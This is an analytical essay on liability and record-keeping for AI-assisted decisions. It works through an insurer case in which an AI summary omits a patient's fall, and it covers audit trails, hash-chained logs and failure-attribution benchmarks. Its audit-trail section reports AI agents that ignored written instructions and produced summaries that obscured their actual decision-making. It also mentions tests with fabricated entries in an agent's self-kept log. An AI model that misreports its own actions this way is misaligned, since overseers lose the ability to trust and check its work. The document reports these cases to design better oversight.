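Choosing one party in advance is attractive mainly because it saves money. An expert might charge 20,000 euros to reconstruct the insurer's process, which could be worth paying in a dispute over 100,000 euros but not to recover a wrongly refused bill of 2,000 euros. For small claims, a fixed rule may be the only one people can afford to use.

The rule can still place responsibility on a party with little control. The clearest example is an employee who signs, but it can also be a small organisation. A practice with two doctors usually can't inspect a large software company's model or negotiate its licence. If the practice had to pay for every error, the developer would have less reason to improve the product, unless the practice could recover the money from the developer or easily switch to a safer product.

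Applying strict liability only to AI could also discourage firms from using tools that are safer than people. Suppose 2% of summaries written by people contain an omission that causes a loss of 100,000 euros, but only half of those omissions are negligent. An insurer that pays only for negligence expects to pay 1,000 euros per summary. If an AI tool makes such omissions in 1.5% of summaries and the insurer must pay for all of them, it expects to pay 1,500 euros per summary. The insurer would save money by keeping the summaries written by people, even though their omissions injure more patients.

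Making the insurer pay for every harmful omission, whichever method it used, would remove this distortion. Handwritten summaries would then cost it 2,000 euros per file and AI summaries 1,500, so it would choose the AI summaries, which are safer. This supports Mukherjee and Chang's proposal whether or not the inputs can be separated.

### The insurer as the responsible party

The table applies each rule to the worked case, as if it were in force where the patient lives.

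| Rule | Who answers to the patient | What the patient must show about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the signer | The supervisor | A careful supervisor would have found the fall |
| Non-delegable duty | The insurer, if it took on the patient's care | The work was negligent |
| AI output as own statement | The insurer | The letter was false or otherwise unlawful |
| California's bar on the autonomy defence | Anyone who was legally at fault | The usual elements of a claim |
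| Mayrhofer's enterprise liability | The insurer | The insurer failed to take a reasonable measure |
| Strict enterprise liability | The insurer | The decision was wrong for this patient |

The insurer is the best party to hold responsible in the worked case. It bought the tools, divided the work and decided how much time the nurse had, and it can spread the cost of an injury over many customers. Its employees should answer to it for their carelessness, but the patient shouldn't have to sue them. The insurer should be able to recover money from the developer of the summary tool if the tool was defective.

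Even if the insurer is the party held responsible, the patient would still have to show, under every rule in the table, that a longer stay would probably have prevented the injury. In the negligence claim, the patient also had to show that the physician would have changed the recommendation after reading about the fall, and a court that multiplied the two probabilities would award nothing. Strict enterprise liability could remove that second requirement if the law judged the insurer's decision against everything in the insurer's own file. The 75% chance that a longer stay would have prevented the injury would then be enough for the patient to recover the whole 100,000 euros, provided that stopping payment on day 14 was wrong.

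That condition could be hard to meet. In the invented panel, 30% of the physicians who knew about the fall still recommended a short stay. A legislator who wanted strict liability would have to specify whether a decision can be wrong when a substantial minority of competent physicians would have made it too.

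## Records needed to reconstruct a decision

Even strict enterprise liability depends on records. A court can't judge the insurer's decision against everything in the original file if the insurer kept only the AI summary. The other methods need different records, so an insurer with excellent cost accounts might still be unable to show who left out the fall.

| Method | Records it needs |
|---|---|
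| Origin test | The document before and after each step, and who made each change |
| Value share | The cost or time of each task |
| Threshold | A list of every tool that could change the file |
| Tracing | A source label for each statement, and a note of which statements the decision used |
| Causal measure | The model version, the prompt (the instructions the model received), the documents it looked up and its settings, so that someone can rerun the step |
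| Judging a sign-off | What the reviewer saw, what they changed and how long they had to read |
| One responsible party | The original file and the final decision |

Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* reports that business software often logs what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the prompt or the documents that shaped a particular result. Some of these records can't be recovered later. Once the nurse saves an edited summary over the AI version, nobody can tell whether the original mentioned the fall. An organisation therefore has to decide which records to keep before it knows which decision will cause harm.

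### What customs law expects of importers

Customs law requires importers to keep records. Tuttle (2020), in *Substantially Transformed or Not, That Is the Question*, explains that US importers must use reasonable care when they declare where goods come from. A false declaration can lead to a penalty, and goods marked with the wrong origin can be charged an extra duty of 10% of their value.

*United States v. Golden Ship Trading Company* (2001) shows what reasonable care means in practice. An importer, Ms Wu, had declared that a shipment of T-shirts came from the Dominican Republic, but the government said they came from China. She answered that she had relied on what the exporter told her. The court held that she had been negligent because she had not tried to verify the information. According to Tuttle, she could have argued that she took reasonable care if she had asked about the shirts'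 origin, or at least tried to check the exporter's credentials and business.

When the US government accuses an importer of negligence over a customs declaration, it must prove that the declaration was false, and the importer must then prove that it was not negligent. EU customs officers can require anyone who declares the origin of goods to prove it. US importers generally have to keep their records for five years, and EU traders for at least three.

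A firm often can't know the origin of a part it bought. EU rules therefore let a supplier give its customer a signed supplier's declaration, which can cover regular deliveries for up to two years. If customs officers doubt a declaration, they can ask the exporter to get a certificate from the supplier. The supplier's own customs office issues this certificate after checking the declaration.

When a developer tells an insurer that its summary tool is reliable, the insurer is in much the same position as Wu. It can't inspect the model, but it can ask how often the tool omitted important facts in tests, and then compare a sample of summaries with the original files. The developer's declaration should name the version it covers, because an update can change what the tool leaves out, whereas a T-shirt's origin doesn't change after delivery.

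### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they operate. Both the developer and the deployer must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. In England, an injured person generally has three years to sue, so a firm that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have deleted them long before a patient's lawyer asked for them. The act also requires developers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but that describes how a system works in general and would not contain a summary of a particular patient's file.

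The act is also vague about what a log must contain. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats six fields as mandatory: the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. The list is sensible, but the act itself specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The paper also describes typical failures, such as recording only a sample of events or not linking logs to the version of the system that was running.

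The 2026 amendment postponed these duties, along with the other high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 at the earliest. The bodies writing the official technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Even after that date, the logging duty would probably not help the patient in the worked case much, because the high-risk rules probably don't cover the summary tool. If they don't, the insurer could lawfully keep no AI log of the step where the fall disappeared.

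### Building an audit trail

An audit trail is a dated record from which someone can reconstruct the steps of a decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a design with three parts. Small pieces of software capture events as they happen, a store accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, and a search tool lets auditors read the entries.

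Ojewale and colleagues' main addition to ordinary technical logging is to put approvals in the same record. In one of their invented examples, a health system introduces an AI tool that drafts visit notes and follow-up plans. Months later, its safety office notices that patients with abnormal test results have waited too long for follow-up. The office needs to know which version of the tool was running, how often clinicians accepted its drafts with few edits, and who approved its wider use and on what evidence. The researchers write that in many organisations these details are scattered among suppliers' documents, software settings and emails. A shared identifier for each version would connect them, so an investigator could trace one patient's note to the meeting that approved the software.

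Software should save records automatically, because neither people nor AI agents reliably do so. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used AI agents to write parts of a nuclear fusion simulation. In long sessions, the agents failed to follow some of their written instructions. The researchers therefore recommend a small program that saves the session log whenever someone submits work, even if the agent hasn't saved it.

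Bhave and colleagues also found that AI-written summaries, meant to make the session logs easier to read, "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making in notable ways". They don't report how often this happened, but even an occasional case is a serious warning, because an investigator who read only the summary would, like the insurer's physician, have no sign of what was missing. They suggest instructing the agent to preserve important decisions in its summaries. It would be safer to use a summary only as an index and keep the full log for as long as anyone might need it.

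Records also need protection from tampering. A common method uses hashes, which are short codes computed from a text that change if anyone alters the text. In the design of *aiAuthZ* (2026), each log entry contains a sequence number, the hash of the previous entry and its own hash. If someone changes entry 5, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 6, and a checking program reports the break. An administrator could still rewrite the chain from entry 5 onwards. The organisation can detect this only if it has already stored the latest hash somewhere the administrator can't change it.

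A hash chain protects only what is in the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) excludes completeness from its goals because it can't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. In a test reported in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28. An insurer's summary tool should therefore not be the only source of information about what it did.

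In a dispute over whether a nurse opened the original file, one authentic log entry can prove that the nurse did. A lack of entries can prove that the nurse didn't, but only if the nurse had no way to open the file without creating an entry.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. *AuditWeave* (2026) measured about 44,600 hash-chained entries per second on a single processor core. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, tested a system that signs each record. It handled 27,193 requests per second when it didn't wait for the disk to store each record, though a crash could erase the latest ones. When it waited, it handled about 242 per second, with a typical delay of 16 milliseconds. That is still about 21 million requests a day, far more than an insurer needs for decisions that take people over an hour. Beshane cautions that a valid signature does not prove that the AI model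 ran, or that the signer didn't keep a second version of the history.

### Rerunning a step from its record

Causal measures need the most detailed records because someone has to repeat the step with one thing changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a log can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it. Anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should normally restore the agent to that point, change only that thing and let it continue.

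The researchers also tested whether a restored copy behaves like the original. They saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed program instead of an AI model to continue from each. The restored copy diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved states omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

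Five restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, even when they all differed from the original. An expert who reran the insurer's tool five times and got the same summary each time could therefore wrongly conclude that it matched the original. The reruns can be properly checked only against the saved original output. But the differences never changed the final result of the task in this experiment, so their practical importance is unknown.

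When a developer runs the model on its own computers, it may be impossible to repeat a step exactly. An expert can still rerun the step many times and report how often a given result occurs. If the tool omitted the fall in 60 of 200 reruns, this would be good evidence that the version was prone to such omissions, which would be useful in a claim against the developer. The reruns would not show what the tool did on the day, but the original output would, if the insurer had kept it.

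### Finding the failed step in a complete record

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether records are enough to find the cause of a failure. Their benchmark, Who&When, consists of failures from 127 systems of AI agents. Experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

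Newer methods do better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one AI agent to turn each log into a map of which step influenced which, and another to search the map. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines the points where one agent used another's work. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small program on failures whose cause was known.

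| Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Who&When, 126 from systems that software assembled | Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| The same | Guo and colleagues | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When, 58 from a system that people designed | Bakish and colleagues | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| The same | Guo and colleagues | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When Pro, 6,257 with an inserted error | Duan and colleagues | 85.1% | 88.5% |
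| TraceElephant, 218 natural failures | Duan and colleagues | Not reported | 27.1% |

The small differences between the first two methods mean little. On the 58 failures, 31.0% is 18 correct answers and 29.3% is 17.

The difference between inserted and natural errors matters much more. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro was built by taking successful runs, inserting one error into each and keeping those that then failed. This gives reliable labels, but an inserted error may be easier to recognise than a natural one. When Duan and colleagues tested their program on types of agent system absent from its training data, it found the right step in 49.0% of cases overall, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always naming the last step. The 88.5% is therefore a poor guide to how well such a program would investigate an unfamiliar office.

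Fuller records help. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) present TraceElephant, a benchmark that includes what each agent received as well as what it produced. Their standard method found the right step in about 30% of cases with complete records, compared with 17% with only the outputs. Being able to rerun the system raised the rate to about 33%. They also judged that output-only logs are not enough for a reliable answer in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. This is a reason for the insurer to save the file that the summary tool received, since the summary alone looks normal.

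The arrangement of a record can matter too. Bakish and colleagues grouped each agent's consecutive steps together, without adding or removing anything. This raised an older model's score from 20.6% to 48.4%, though a newer model gained only 2.4 percentage points.

Guo and colleagues show why a record needs to include how each agent used its sources, as well as what those sources were. In one of their examples, a program correctly reports that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy. A source label would correctly list the program as the source of the answer, so an investigator who relied on the label alone would blame the program instead of the agent's misreading. Adding information about how each agent had used its sources improved accuracy in identifying the faulty step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points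 in all four sets of failures tested, while adding information about the sources alone had mixed results.

Identifying the faulty step is difficult partly because experts disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark the faulty steps in 289 logs, and the experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts that it began by writing code. A benchmark with a single correct answer counts one of these reasonable views as wrong, so low scores partly reflect an unclear question.

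The two definitions of the decisive step would give different answers in the worked case. If correcting the AI omission would have prevented the injury, Who&When's definition selects the omission, because it is the earliest such error. Chen and colleagues blame a later checker whose job was to catch the mistake, so their definition selects the nurse. A complete record supports both answers, and choosing between them requires a decision about duties.

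These benchmarks also involve AI agents whose messages are all recorded. An office has conversations, habits and pressures that no software captures, so its failures are probably harder to explain.

### Disclosure of AI use

An organisation could ask its staff to report when they use AI, but experience in academic publishing suggests that many won't. For *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025), He and Bu searched 164,579 full-text publications for disclosures of AI use. According to *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), about 70% of the journals they analysed had a policy on AI, but only about 0.1% of the publications since 2023 that they examined explicitly disclosed using it. Statistical signs in the texts suggested that use was much more common.

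People disclose more when asked directly. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found statements about AI in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference where authors write their own statements, and in 40% of papers at EMNLP, a language-processing conference that uses a checklist. These rates are only roughly comparable with those for journals, because computer scientists may be more open about AI than other researchers.

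A statement can also be nearly worthless as a record. An identical one appeared in 95 ICLR submissions, so it can hardly have described how each paper was produced. Glickman, a panellist at an editors' discussion recorded in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), observed that after repeated exchanges with an AI system, even an honest author may struggle to reconstruct where their own reasoning ended and the AI's help began.

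Authors may also have a reason not to disclose AI use. *When disclosure rules are not enough* describes a study in which non-experts could think less of a researcher who disclosed it if they knew nothing about how the researcher had checked the output. A nurse could reasonably fear the same reaction from a manager. It would be better for the insurer's software to record AI use automatically and prompt staff only about use it can't detect, such as a chatbot on a private phone. The question should be specific, because "Did you paste any part of this file into another tool?" is easier to answer honestly than "How much did AI contribute?"

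### Records at other firms, privacy and cost

The insurer usually holds only part of the evidence. It may have the summary, while its software supplier has the prompt and the developer has the model version. Piernot notes that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. A court can order some firms to disclose documents, but it can't recover logs they have already deleted. The insurer should therefore secure access to the evidence when it buys the tool. The contract could require the supplier to announce each change of model, keep old versions available for testing and preserve its logs for as long as a patient can sue.

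A detailed audit trail of medical decisions is another place from which someone could steal medical data. *aiAuthZ* partly addresses this risk by erasing the encrypted content of an entry when the storage period ends, but keeping the hashes so the chain can still be checked. The insurer could then prove that step 1 took place and when, but nobody could read the logged summary to see whether it mentioned the fall. If the patient had kept a copy, a hash of the summary could still confirm that the copy was genuine. However, hashes don't hide short entries well. If an entry is just a number of days from 1 to 100, someone who knows how the system computes the hashes can try every number and see which one matches.

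Staff have privacy interests too. A record of how long a nurse spent on each page could protect the nurse by proving that the workload was impossible, but a manager could also use it to demand faster work. The insurer could limit this use by showing managers only averages and opening individual records only after a complaint.

Storage costs money, and Bhave and colleagues found that raw logs accumulate quickly. They suggest keeping recent logs in full and compressing or simplifying older ones. Compression that preserves every word is harmless, but simplifying is riskier for medical decisions because an injury may be discovered only after useful details have been removed.

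Good records can help the other side, which is a bigger obstacle to keeping them than storage. In an invented example, a patient with a valid claim for 100,000 euros has a 60% chance of proving it with full records and a 20% chance without them. Keeping no records then saves the insurer an average of 40,000 euros per injury. If the insurer had to prove that its process was sound whenever records were missing, and this raised the patient's chance of winning without them to 80%, keeping records would save the insurer an average of 20,000 euros. Customs law similarly encourages record-keeping, because a trader who can't prove a favourable origin may have to pay the higher duty. As with unlabelled statements, putting the burden of proof on the organisation would be fairest where the law had already stated which records it had to keep.

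### A minimum record for step 1

A useful record at step 1 can be short. The entries below are an invented example for the worked case and assume a 200-page file that mentions the fall on page 87.

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and step | Case number, step 1, 9:02 to 9:35 |
| Original file | Saved copy as of 9:02, 200 pages |
| What the AI tool received | All 200 pages |
| AI tool | Developer, model version, prompt and settings |
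| AI output | Unedited summary, with a page number for each statement |
| What the nurse opened | The summary only, although the original file was available |
| What the nurse changed | Corrected one drug dose and added a contact |
| Check against the original file | None for falls, none for seizures |
| Time available | 30 minutes per summary |
| Handover | Final version, which the physician received at 9:35 |

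An investigator could establish from these entries that the AI tool received the page about the fall, and that the tool, not the nurse, left the fall out of the summary. The nurse did not look for it, however. The insurer could not reasonably have expected the nurse to read the whole file in 30 minutes, since that would have taken four hours at 300 words a page and 250 words a minute. But searching the file for the word "fall" would have taken seconds, and the insurer could have made that search part of the procedure.

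A record of which pages the tool received could change who pays. If the tool had received only the first 80 pages, it could not have reported a fall recorded on page 87. The fault would then probably lie with whoever connected the tool to the insurer's files, and the model's developer might have a complete defence. An investigator could not tell from a log containing only the finished summary whether the tool had received page 87.

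The software should record everything it can automatically, including when no check was made. If the nurse had to enter this by hand, a blank could mean either that the nurse checked nothing or that the nurse forgot to record a check. The insurer should store the record where neither the AI tool nor the nurse can change it, and keep it at least until the patient can no longer sue.

No record of step 1 can show what the physician would have recommended after reading about the fall, so answering that question would still require something like a panel of other physicians. But the insurer could collect better evidence about step 2 by having the physician write down a number of days before opening the AI prediction. If the physician wrote 20 and then changed it to 14, the record would show how far the recommendation moved after the physician saw the prediction.
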